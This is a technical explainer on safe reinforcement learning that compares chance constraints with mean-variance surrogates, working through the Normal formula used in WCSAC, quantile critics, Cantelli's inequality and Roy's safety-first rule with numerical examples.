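# Replacing Chance Constraints with Mean-Variance Limits in Safe Reinforcement Learning, and When Heavy Tails Break the Guarantee

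## What a chance constraint asks of a learned policy

A chance constraint caps the probability of an unwanted outcome. For example, it might require that a warehouse robot bump into someone on no more than one shift in a thousand. Engineers who use reinforcement learning often want to impose such a constraint, but they seldom train against it directly. Instead, they commonly limit the mean and variance of a measure of harm. Whether this keeps the probability within the cap depends on how that measure is distributed, especially how often extreme values occur.

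### Policies, episodes and costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point or a time limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, an objective that does not itself prohibit unsafe actions, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian while taking a shortcut.

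In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost, which measures harm, as well as a reward. In Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated test tasks, some robots navigate among hazards and others run under a speed limit, with a cost of one for every step above the limit. The cost return, C, is the sum of the costs over an episode. Even under the same policy, C varies between episodes because starting positions vary and the surroundings (and often the policy) behave partly at random. C is therefore random, and a designer has to decide which feature of its distribution to limit.

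The standard approach is to limit the mean cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that maximises expected total reward while keeping the expected cost return, μ, under a limit ℓ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the field's most popular formulations and give a practical reason: expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. A designer can therefore subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward at each step, run an ordinary learning algorithm on the difference, and raise the multiple whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. The same method works for language models, where the reward measures helpfulness and the cost measures harm. If the designer knows exactly how the environment responds to actions, the CMDP reduces to a linear program, as Lu and Yi (2026)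 point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, and linear programs are among the easiest optimisation problems to solve.

### What a limit on the mean lets through

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it passes, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. A policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same mean, so a training method that reacts only to the gap between mean and limit penalises the two policies equally.

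Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) raise a different objection in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. A CMDP can accept a policy that commits a safety violation in every episode, as long as the total stays under the threshold. This is the wrong standard for a self-driving car, where even one collision is too many.

A safety guarantee that holds "with high probability" is not necessarily a chance constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem that limits expected cost with high probability over the randomness of the learning process, but any single episode may still exceed that limit.

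### The constraint and its origin

The chance constraint limits the probability itself:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the cost limit, above which an episode counts as unsafe, and ε is the violation threshold, the largest share of unsafe episodes the designer will accept. The left-hand side is the policy's violation probability. For the 90-and-10 policy with ℓ = 25, this probability is 0.10, so the policy fails the constraint at ε = 0.01 or ε = 0.05. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) gives 0.05 or less as typical for ε.

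Chance constraints grew out of work in the 1950s on scheduling heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. Charnes and Cooper did this work with Symonds, of Esso Standard Oil (*Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, 1958). Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, later recalled that the first model for Standard Oil of New Jersey was a game against nature, in which nature foresees every plan and picks the worst weather available. They found this "clairvoyant malevolence" a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had failed to do so several times, and only emergency measures from outside had made up the shortfall. The planners needed a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", so they wrote it as a constraint that had to hold with at least a specified probability.

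A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that are bad, but not how bad they are, so it is not simply a stricter version of a limit on the mean. With ε = 0.10, the 90-and-10 policy passes, and it would still pass if its ten bad episodes had a cost of 10,000 each, even though the mean would then be 1,000.

A chance constraint also permits violations up to a probability ε, and a good optimiser may use all of that margin. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents controllers that steer into violations because failing lowers their cost, which in that work means the running expense the controller tries to minimise (the counterpart of reward here). In one simple simulated environment, the safe runs cost 16.38 on average and the unsafe ones 0.96. The paper's remedy is to optimise only the performance of the safe runs. The unsafe runs in the same environment then cost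 6.85, so failing no longer offers much advantage. Anyone who sets ε at one per cent should probably expect a violation rate close to one per cent, unless safe behaviour also happens to earn more reward.

### The vocabulary of tails

The rest of the subject needs a handful of statistical terms, and the 90-and-10 policy supplies a number for most of them.

Its mean is 10. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Ninety episodes lie 10 below the mean and ten lie 90 above it, so the variance is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 8,100 = 900. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance, here 30, and is in the same units as the cost.

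The 0.95 quantile of episode cost is the smallest value that at least 95 per cent of episodes do not exceed. For this policy it is 100, while the 0.90 quantile is 0. People in finance call the (1−ε) quantile of a loss the value at risk, or VaR. A chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on VaR, because at most a fraction ε of episodes have a cost above ℓ exactly when the (1−ε) quantile is no higher than ℓ.

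Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost return over the worst fraction ε of episodes. With ε = 0.10, the worst tenth consists of the ten bad episodes, and CVaR is 100. With ε = 0.20, the worst fifth also includes ten harmless episodes, and CVaR drops to 50. Unlike VaR, CVaR depends on how bad the worst episodes are. At ε = 0.10 this policy has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 100, so it meets a limit of 25 on VaR but not on CVaR. CVaR is never below VaR, so any policy with CVaR under ℓ also meets the chance constraint.

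The last term is the heavy tail. The tail of a distribution is the part far out at the extreme, and what matters is how fast the probability shrinks there. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, use adult height as their example of a quantity without a heavy tail: American men average 5 feet 9 inches, and most are within 10 inches of that. Wealth is different, since some people own thousands of times as much as others. Formally, a distribution has a heavy tail if its tail shrinks more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. (The term has looser uses too. As Nair and his co-authors remark, five people from different fields may well give five definitions.)

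Two distributions from their book show the size of the difference. An exponential quantity with mean 1 exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. A Pareto (power-law) quantity with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2 exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and 20 once in 400. Doubling the threshold therefore makes the exponential event about 22,000 times rarer but the Pareto event only four times rarer. Some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite variance, which is a problem for any method that starts from the variance.

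### Why not train against the constraint directly?

In principle, any CMDP algorithm can handle the chance constraint directly. If each episode has a cost of one when C exceeds ℓ and zero otherwise, its expected cost is the violation probability, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost.

A chance constraint gives the agent little to learn from, because it records only whether each episode broke the limit. An episode that ends at 99 when the limit is 100 is recorded as 0, the same as an episode in which nothing went wrong, so the agent gets no warning as it drifts towards the limit. A violation is recorded as 1, which gives little clue as to which of perhaps a thousand actions caused it. Violations are also rare by design. If the true violation probability is 0.01, a batch of 100 episodes contains no violations about 37 per cent of the time.

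In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) measure the error of the indicator estimate by its relative variance, which is its variance divided by the square of the quantity being estimated. For a violation probability p and a batch of N episodes, the relative variance scales as 1/(pN). To get a standard error of a tenth of p, a designer needs about 9,900 episodes when p is 0.01 and about a million when p is 0.0001. Each training update changes the policy, so the designer must repeat much of this sampling.

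The constraint also lacks the step-by-step structure of expected cost. The expected total is the sum of the expected costs at each step, but whether the total exceeds the limit depends on the whole episode, so the right action can depend on the cost already incurred. An agent that has used 95 of its 100 units of budget should drive differently from one that has used five, even at the same spot on the same road. Lu and Yi therefore let the policy depend on the remaining budget as well as the state.

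Then there is the shape of the set of acceptable decisions. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it, and much of the theory of efficient optimisation relies on this. Chance constraints generally give sets that are not convex, even in small problems. Küçükyavuz and Jiang reproduce one in which a planner picks two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and wants 2x₁ − x₂ to cover one random requirement and x₁ + 2x₂ to cover another, both at once, with probability at least 0.6. Their table of nine scenarios gives the following:

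| Decision (x₁, x₂) | Probability of covering both | Acceptable at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.35) | 0.66 | yes |
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.70 | yes |
| (0.525, 0.425), halfway between | 0.46 | no |

The average of two plans that satisfy a chance constraint can violate it, so the set of acceptable plans may not be convex. Chance-constrained problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving all of them. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) observe that solving one efficiently requires both a convex set and a probability that one can compute, a combination they call a "rare commodity". Their simplest example of it is normally distributed data.

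For deep reinforcement learning, the loss of convexity probably matters less than the rarity of the signal. Expected cost is already non-convex in a neural network's weights, and practitioners manage despite this.

Direct training is still possible. Chen and colleagues attributed the field's habit of limiting cumulative costs to the lack of a formula for the gradient of the probability, which gives the direction in which to adjust the policy, and they supplied one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives gradients for a broad class of constraints on whole episodes, including a cap on the probability of collision, and transfers policies trained in simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without retraining. Its guarantee gets tighter as the number of episodes per update grows. To estimate the violation probability to within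 half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence at each update, its sufficient condition calls for roughly 350,000 episodes per update, not counting those needed to estimate the gradient. Worst-case conditions like this usually overstate what is needed in practice, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

### Surrogates and a running example

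Most researchers instead train against a surrogate, a condition that is easier to handle and stands in for the chance constraint. A surrogate is a safe approximation if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint. The limit on CVaR is one such approximation.

Safe approximations rule out some policies that satisfy the chance constraint, along with those that violate it. Wachi and colleagues describe one that replaces the probability of ever entering an unsafe state with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone in one episode out of 200 and stays there for ten steps each time. Its violation probability is 0.005, well within the limit of ε = 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the limit, so the approximation rules out its policy.

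The surrogates at issue from here on use only the mean and standard deviation of the cost return. They have the form

μ + kσ ≤ ℓ,

where k, the safety factor, is the number of standard deviations that must fit between the mean and the limit. Take a policy whose cost return has mean μ = 40 and standard deviation σ = 20. An episode is unsafe above ℓ = 100, and the designer allows one unsafe episode in a hundred, ε = 0.01. The limit lies 60 units above the mean, or three standard deviations, so the policy passes for any k up to 3 and fails for anything larger.

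Researchers in safe reinforcement learning judge such a policy in three ways. Some assume that the cost return is Normally distributed, which gives a k below 3, so they accept the policy. Others use Cantelli's inequality to get a k that is valid for every distribution with this mean and variance, and they reject the policy because that k is far above 3. A third group measures the tail directly, from the worst episodes or from a learned model of the whole cost distribution, and would not judge the policy from its mean of 40 and standard deviation of 20 alone.

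## The case for the Normal formula

If the cost return is Normal, a designer can replace the chance constraint with a limit on the return's mean and variance without changing which policies are allowed. The formula also takes very little computation. Operations researchers were using it by the 1960s, and reinforcement learning researchers took it up again around 2019.

### From a probability to two numbers

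Suppose that C is Normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then Z = (C − μ)/σ is a standard Normal quantity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An episode is unsafe when C > ℓ, which is the same event as Z > (ℓ − μ)/σ. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Normal quantity is at most z, then

P(C > ℓ) = 1 − Φ((ℓ − μ)/σ).

The chance constraint requires this to be at most ε, so Φ((ℓ − μ)/σ) must be at least 1 − ε. Since Φ always increases, applying its inverse to both sides keeps the inequality the same way round:

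(ℓ − μ)/σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

Let k stand for the right-hand side, the (1−ε) quantile of the standard Normal distribution. Multiplying by σ and rearranging gives

μ + kσ ≤ ℓ.

Each step is reversible, so the two conditions are equivalent. The safety factor k is 1.64 for ε = 0.05, 2.33 for ε = 0.01 and 3.09 for ε = 0.001.

For the policy with μ = 40, σ = 20 and ℓ = 100, the limit is three standard deviations above the mean. Under the Normal assumption, the policy's violation probability is 1 − Φ(3), or 0.135 per cent, so it passes easily at ε = 0.01. The left-hand side of the surrogate is 40 + 2.326 × 20 ≈ 86.5, which is 13.5 below the limit, so the agent could incur more cost to earn more reward. At ε = 0.001 the left-hand side is 101.8 and the policy just fails.

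Assuming that the cost return is Normal also makes rare violations much easier to estimate, because a designer can estimate μ and σ and calculate the violation probability from the formula. If the assumption holds, estimating a probability of 0.01 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 2,600 episodes, compared with 9,900 when counting violations directly. For a probability of 0.0001, it takes about 12,400 episodes instead of a million. Every episode contributes to the estimate, including those far below the limit, so the agent gets a warning as its costs drift upwards. The reduction in episodes comes entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution, which substitutes for unsafe episodes that nobody has observed.

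### Deterministic equivalents and the cone

Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed how to turn chance-constrained problems into problems with no random elements for three objectives: maximising an expected value, minimising a variance, and maximising the probability of a good enough result. Each resulting problem was a convex program. They restricted the planner to linear decision rules, in which each decision is a constant plus fixed multiples of the random quantities observed. Like a reinforcement learning policy, such a rule maps observations to decisions. The restriction helps because a linear function of jointly Normal data is also Normal.

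The convexity is easiest to see in a single linear constraint. A planner chooses quantities x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and each unit of xᵢ uses a random amount aᵢ of some resource. Total use must stay within b with probability at least 1 − ε. If the aᵢ are jointly Normal with means ā and covariance matrix Σ, total use is Normal with mean āᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), and the chance constraint becomes

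āᵀx + k√(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

When ε ≤ 0.5, k is zero or positive, and the plan halfway between any two acceptable plans also satisfies the constraint. Its mean use is the average of the two means, and its standard deviation is at most the average of the two standard deviations, because random variations can partly cancel when the planner mixes plans. The set of acceptable plans is therefore convex. When ε is above 0.5, k is negative, so extra variation helps the planner and a mixture of two acceptable plans can fail. In the nine-scenario example from Küçükyavuz and Jiang, the average of two acceptable plans was unacceptable, which could not happen with a single linear constraint, Normal data and a small ε.

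This form is now called a second-order cone constraint. The points (y, t) for which the length of the vector y is at most t form a cone, and the constraint requires the vector kΣ^(1/2)x, paired with the slack b − āᵀx, to lie inside it. Standard solvers handle such problems efficiently. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, had already squared the constraint to get a quadratic inequality, together with the condition that mean use must not exceed mean supply.

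In a numerical example of Hillier's, a planner has five yes-or-no choices. Each uses 10 units on average, with a variance of 10, and supply averages 50 with a variance of 50. On averages alone, the planner could say yes to all five. With a safety margin of k = 2 standard deviations, the planner can say yes to only three, because three choices give 30 + 2√80 = 47.9, which is under 50, while four give 59.0.

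The convexity does not carry over to deep reinforcement learning, even if every cost return is Normal, but the trainer still has a smooth formula to differentiate.

### Other shapes, same form

The derivation used only one property of the Normal distribution, which is that standardising C gives the same distribution under every policy. Any location-scale family has this property, because its members are all shifted and stretched copies of one shape. We can therefore write C = μ + σW, where W has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a fixed distribution. The chance constraint is then exactly μ + kσ ≤ ℓ, where k is the (1−ε) quantile of W. Hillier similarly required that the mean and variance completely determine the quantiles.

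The table compares three distribution shapes. The Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is symmetric like the Normal but has power-law tails with a tail index of 3. The shifted exponential has a hard minimum and a long right tail, though not a heavy one. The last column applies each shape to the policy with mean 40, standard deviation 20 and limit 100.

| Shape of the cost return | k at ε = 0.05 | k at ε = 0.01 | k at ε = 0.001 | Violation probability |
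|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 0.135% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.36 | 2.62 | 5.90 | 0.69% |
| Shifted exponential | 2.00 | 3.61 | 5.91 | 1.83% |

The policy is unsafe about five times as often with the Student t shape as with the Normal. It still passes at ε = 0.01 with the Student t shape, but fails with the exponential shape. At ε = 0.05, the Student t distribution needs a smaller k than the Normal because so much of its variance comes from a few very distant values.

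The formula can therefore be defended without assuming a Normal distribution, provided the standardised shape is known and stays the same as the policy changes. The second condition is demanding because training may change the shape as well as the mean and the spread. In the planner's problem, the distribution of total use must also keep its shape for every choice of x. Jointly Normal data guarantee this, but independent Student t data do not, because their sum has a different shape from its parts. For problems with several decisions at each stage, *The Triangular E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming with Stochastic A-Matrix* therefore uses stable distributions, which keep their shape when added. The Normal is the only stable distribution with a finite variance.

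When the distribution's shape is unknown, Hillier allowed a worst-case k from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality (also called Cantelli's inequality), but warned that it would usually be much larger than necessary.

### Why a sum of costs might be Normal

The usual reason to expect a Normal cost return is the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent random quantities is approximately Normal if none of them dominates, and a cost return may be the sum of the costs of a thousand steps. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) includes a toy game in which this argument works. A spy goes on 100 missions and leaves a random amount of evidence on each, drawn independently from a uniform distribution whose range depends on how boldly the spy acts. The total evidence is very close to Normal.

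The steps in a robot's episode depend on each other, because a robot that is inside a hazard now will probably still be there at the next step. Hillier noted in 1966 that the theorem holds under fairly weak conditions for independent quantities but needs "rather strong conditions" for dependent ones. Dependence also affects the spread. If each of 1,000 steps independently had a 4 per cent chance of a cost of one, the cost return would have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of only 6.2. For the standard deviation to get close to 20, the costs have to arrive in clumps. If the episode had 100 independent blocks of ten steps, each with a 4 per cent chance of a cost of one at all ten steps and no cost otherwise, the mean would still be 40 but the standard deviation would be 19.6.

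This clumped version is still a sum of 100 independent terms, so the theorem applies. But the theorem bounds the absolute error in the probabilities, and a chance constraint with a small ε depends on the relative error far from the centre. The clumped cost return exceeds 100 in 0.22 per cent of episodes, while the matching Normal gives 0.11 per cent, which is good enough for ε = 0.01. The return exceeds 150 in about 2.4 episodes per million, while the Normal gives about one per hundred million. The absolute error there is tiny, but the Normal figure is too low by a factor of more than 200. The Berry–Esseen theorem, the standard bound on the absolute error, guarantees only that the error in this example is below about 0.22, a bound too large to help a designer whose ε is 0.01.

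Some randomness also enters only once per episode and never averages out. If half the maps are crowded and half are empty, the distribution of the cost return has two humps however long the episode lasts. A second game by Yang and colleagues also produces two humps. The agency reviews each spy after five missions and dismisses those who have gathered too little information, so most totals are either small or large.

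The central limit argument is therefore strongest for long episodes with a moderate ε and many small costs whose correlations fade quickly over time, and weakest for rare collisions.

### Worst-case soft actor-critic

The best-known use of the Normal formula in safe reinforcement learning is worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) introduced in *WCSAC* as an extension of soft actor-critic. In an actor-critic method, one neural network (the actor) is the policy, and others (the critics) predict the future totals that follow from a given state and action. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions and learns from stored experience, so it needs fewer new and possibly unsafe episodes. An earlier extension, SAC-Lagrangian, added a cost critic, which predicts expected future cost.

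Yang and colleagues raised the usual objection to limiting only the expected cost, which is that individual episodes can still often exceed the limit. In their two-step example, a policy has an expected cost of 1.8, within the limit of 1.95, but its actual cost exceeds the limit in 81 per cent of episodes.

WCSAC has two cost networks, one for the mean Q(s, a) of future cost from state s and action a, and one for its variance V(s, a). Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, had devised this kind of critic for rewards. Suppose that the current step costs c and leads to state s′, where the policy picks a′. With a discount factor γ, which makes later costs count for less, the target for the mean is the familiar

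Q(s, a) = c + γE[Q(s′, a′)].

The variance is the mean square of the future cost minus the square of its mean. Expanding the square of "cost now plus discounted cost later" gives the target

V(s, a) = c² + 2γcE[Q(s′, a′)] + γ²E[V(s′, a′) + Q(s′, a′)²] − Q(s, a)².

When the mean is already correct, this simplifies to γ² times the sum of the expected variance remaining at the next step and the variance of the predicted mean across possible next steps. Both updates are exact for any cost with a finite variance, so they don't require a Normal distribution.

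The loss, which measures how far the networks are from their targets, does treat both predictions as Normal distributions. It is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two Normals on a line it is

(Q₁ − Q₂)² + (√V₁ − √V₂)².

The mean network trains on the first term and the variance network on the second.

The assumption matters most in the next step, where WCSAC turns the mean and variance into a CVaR. For a standard Normal quantity with density φ, the average of the worst fraction α is φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α. The estimated CVaR is therefore

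Γ(s, a) = Q(s, a) + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α] √V(s, a).

Here α is the risk level, which has the same role as ε. The formula again has the form μ + kσ, with k = 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. If costs were Normal, holding CVaR at the limit with α = 0.1 would keep the violation probability at about 4 per cent.

The actor then maximises predicted reward minus κΓ, plus the bonus for varied actions. The multiplier κ sets how heavily risk counts against reward. Its loss is κ(d − Γ), where d is the cost limit, so gradient descent raises κ while the estimated CVaR is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. After each batch of experience, the algorithm updates the critics, the actor and the multiplier together.

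Because the critics predict discounted cost, the limit needs discounting too. Yang and colleagues convert it as if cost accrued evenly over the episode, which turns a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps into about 2.5 when γ = 0.99. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a critic's forecast of discounted cost from one state and action is not interchangeable with an episode's undiscounted total cost, which a chance constraint usually limits. Discounting also weakens the central limit argument. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum over 1,000 steps averages out randomness about as well as 200 equally weighted steps would.

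Yang and colleagues chose the Normal mainly for its closed form. Sampling enough long episodes to estimate CVaR directly would have been too expensive, and the formula needs only one more network than SAC-Lagrangian. They tested the trained policies on a simple navigation task with one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15, using 300 episodes for each method:

| Method | Mean cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Mean reward |
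|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 141.8, more than nine times the limit. Each WCSAC policy met the CVaR limit for its own α, but only the most cautious kept the mean cost of its worst tenth under 15. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from one easy task, with three training runs per method and 30 episodes in each worst tenth. The costs were also plainly not Normal. The worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly all of the mean cost for SAC-Lagrangian and for WCSAC at α = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The Normal formula still produced safer policies here, even though it assumes Normal episode costs.

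### The move to a quantile critic

Yang and colleagues soon published a follow-up paper that keeps the rest of WCSAC but adds a version whose critic learns the quantiles of future cost instead of its mean and variance. They added it because the Normal critic extracts only one number beyond the mean from the agent's experience, and because it can underestimate the tail even when its mean and variance are correct.

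The spy games test the second reason fairly cleanly. In the game with near-Normal totals, both the Normal and quantile critics kept CVaR under the limit, though the Normal critic was more over-cautious at low α. In the game with two-humped totals, the Normal critic was safe for α between 0.7 and 1, where k is small and the estimate depends mostly on the mean. It became increasingly unsafe as α fell, while the quantile critic stayed within the limit throughout.

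Their results on harder robot tasks look worse for the Normal formula but are weaker evidence about it. On a task with several hazards and a limit of 25, the Normal version at α = 0.5 had a mean cost of 37.2, compared with 20.8 for the quantile version. CVaR is never below the mean, so any critic with a roughly correct mean would have rated that policy unsafe, whatever shape it assumed. At α = 1, where k is zero and the Normal formula reduces to the mean, the mean costs were 40.4 for the Normal version and 23.4 for the quantile version. Yang and colleagues found that the multiplier had settled at a small value because the critic wrongly rated the policy as safe. The networks probably learned the mean poorly, so these runs cannot show how much harm the Normal shape did.

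### A separate Normal for every state and action

Tang and colleagues gave two reasons for using a Normal critic in their simulated driving tasks, where the agent had to turn across traffic or merge into it. First, losses were bounded because the worst outcome was a collision, which carried a penalty of 50 points of reward, so a light-tailed distribution was not a serious restriction. Second, the critic fitted a separate Normal to each state and action, so the overall distribution, which mixes many of these, could still have several humps.

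A bound on losses guarantees a finite variance, but it helps with the tail only if the bound is near the limit. A robot with a cost of up to one per step can accumulate a cost of 1,000 over 1,000 steps, which is 40 times a limit of 25. The second argument is better, because conditioning on the state and action removes a lot of variation. A car halfway through a clear junction has a much more predictable future than a car picked at random. But a constraint on the whole episode applies at the start, when nearly all the randomness is still to come. Even in mid-manoeuvre, the driving task has two main outcomes, a collision at −50 or a completed manoeuvre worth at least 5 points, and a single bell curve describes them badly.

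The proof that the method's gradient is correct also covers only the case where both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Future reward then has no variance, so CVaR equals the mean.

Tang and colleagues mistakenly print the coefficient of the standard deviation as φ(α)/Φ(α), and Zhang and Sjölund (2023) repeat the error in *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*. As printed, the coefficient never exceeds 0.80, but the correct value at α = 0.01 is 2.67. An agent coded from the printed formula would therefore be far less cautious than intended. The formula in WCSAC is correct.

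The driving results still support the method as a way to make an agent more careful. With faster and denser traffic than in training, the left-turn policy collided in 15 to 26 per cent of trials at α = 1 and in none at α = 0.3 or below. Each figure comes from 100 trials, and a run of 100 without a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The experiment shows that a larger k led to fewer collisions, but not that the probability attached to k was right. A designer could reasonably increase k until test results are good enough, even without believing the Normal formula.

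Even when the Normal formula is used only to adjust how cautious the agent is, it can stop working if costs are rare. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) adapted WCSAC to urban driving in *GIN* and observed that with sparse cost signals, the learned variance shrinks and the estimated CVaR falls back towards the mean. If the critic's training data contains almost no collisions, σ is close to zero and increasing k changes little. They made costs more frequent by predicting where nearby vehicles would go and assigning costs to risky situations before any collision happened.

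## The case for a bound that holds for every distribution

The Normal formula gives the right probability only if the designer knows the shape of the cost return's distribution and training does not change it. A designer who doubts either condition can use Cantelli's inequality instead. It bounds the violation probability for every distribution with a given mean and variance, so it still holds if the shape changes during training, but it requires a much larger safety factor.

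### The inequality and its proof

For a cost return C with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and for any λ > 0,

P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

Francesco Paolo Cantelli published this in 1928, though it goes back to work by Chebyshev in 1874.

The proof uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has mean m, it reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. (If it reached t more often, those occasions alone would push the mean above m.)

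First, shift the deviation C − μ by some number u ≥ 0. Whenever C − μ ≥ λ, we also have C − μ + u ≥ λ + u. Both sides are positive, so squaring keeps the inequality the same way round, and (C − μ + u)² ≥ (λ + u)². The squared quantity on the left is never negative. Its mean is σ² + u², because C − μ has mean zero and the cross term vanishes. Markov's inequality therefore gives

P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)².

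This holds for every u ≥ 0, so we can choose the u that minimizes the right-hand side. Substituting that value, u = σ²/λ, gives Cantelli's inequality.

To get a surrogate, set λ = ℓ − μ and require the bound to be at most ε. Rearranging gives (1 − ε)σ² ≤ ε(ℓ − μ)², and taking square roots gives

μ + √((1−ε)/ε) σ ≤ ℓ.

This constraint has the same form as the Normal surrogate, with a different k. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint, whatever the distribution of its cost return.

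The better-known Chebyshev inequality, P(|C − μ| ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/λ², comes from the same proof with u = 0. It is two-sided, so it also covers episodes with unusually low costs, which a safety constraint doesn't need to limit. Its safety factor is 1/√ε, which is 1.41 at ε = 0.5, compared with 1 for Cantelli. At ε = 0.01 the two factors are almost the same, at 10 and 9.95.

### A policy that attains the bound

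For the policy with μ = 40, σ = 20 and ℓ = 100, λ is 60 and Cantelli's bound is 400/(400 + 3,600), or 10 per cent. The Normal formula gives 0.135 per cent, about 74 times less.

The 10 per cent bound is the lowest that the mean and variance alone can guarantee. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and 33.3 in the others. Its mean is 10 + 30 = 40, and its variance is 0.1 × 60² + 0.9 × 6.67² = 400, so its standard deviation is 20. It reaches 100 in exactly 10 per cent of episodes. An episode is unsafe only above 100, but moving the bad outcome to 100.1, with the same mean and variance, still gives a violation probability of 9.97 per cent. A policy with Normal costs can have the same mean and variance, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can accept one policy and reject the other.

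The bad episodes here end only just over the limit, so it doesn't help to know that costs are never negative or that an episode of 1,000 steps cannot cost more than 1,000. This policy's costs already meet both conditions.

The example is not especially contrived. Cantelli's bound is exact at the higher cost for every policy with just two possible costs, and a robot that either finishes its task cleanly or crashes comes close to that description. The policy that costs 0 in 90 of every 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten also fits, and the bound on its probability of reaching 100 is exactly 10 per cent. The bound is exact only when the bad outcomes lie right at the limit, so with a limit of 25 the bound for the same policy is 80 per cent, although the true probability is still 10 per cent.

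The table compares the two safety factors. The last two columns give the largest standard deviation that each surrogate allows when the policy's mean is 40 and the limit is 100.

| ε | Normal k | Cantelli k | Largest σ, Normal | Largest σ, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 3 | 46.8 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 9.95 | 25.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 31.6 | 19.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.000001 | 4.75 | 1,000 | 12.6 | 0.06 |

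The policy exactly meets the limit at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01, the left-hand side of the surrogate rises to 239, far above the limit. To pass, the agent would have to cut its standard deviation from 20 to about 6 without raising the mean.

For small ε, Cantelli's factor grows like 1/√ε, so making violations 100 times rarer requires ten times the margin. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the policy would need almost the same cost in every episode. The factor is also far larger than many plausible cost distributions require. At ε = 0.01, a factor of 3.61 is enough for the shifted exponential and 2.62 for the Student t with three degrees of freedom. The case for Cantelli is strongest at moderate ε, or where a designer has good reason to fear a cluster of episodes just past the limit.

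### Roy's safety-first rule

Economists used this kind of reasoning before the term "chance constraint" existed. In 1952, A. D. Roy considered an investor who fears a return at or below some disaster level d and knows only the mean m and standard deviation s of each portfolio's return. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of disaster is at most s²/(m − d)². Roy's "safety first" rule minimizes this bound by choosing the portfolio with the largest (m − d)/s.

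For costs, the corresponding ratio is (ℓ − μ)/σ, which is 3 for the running example. A mean-variance surrogate requires this ratio to be at least k. The Normal and Cantelli formulas both give a lower probability as the ratio rises, so they rank policies in the same order and differ only in the probabilities they give. A designer who wants to make an agent more cautious can therefore use the ratio without deciding which formula is right, but a designer who has promised a particular ε has to decide.

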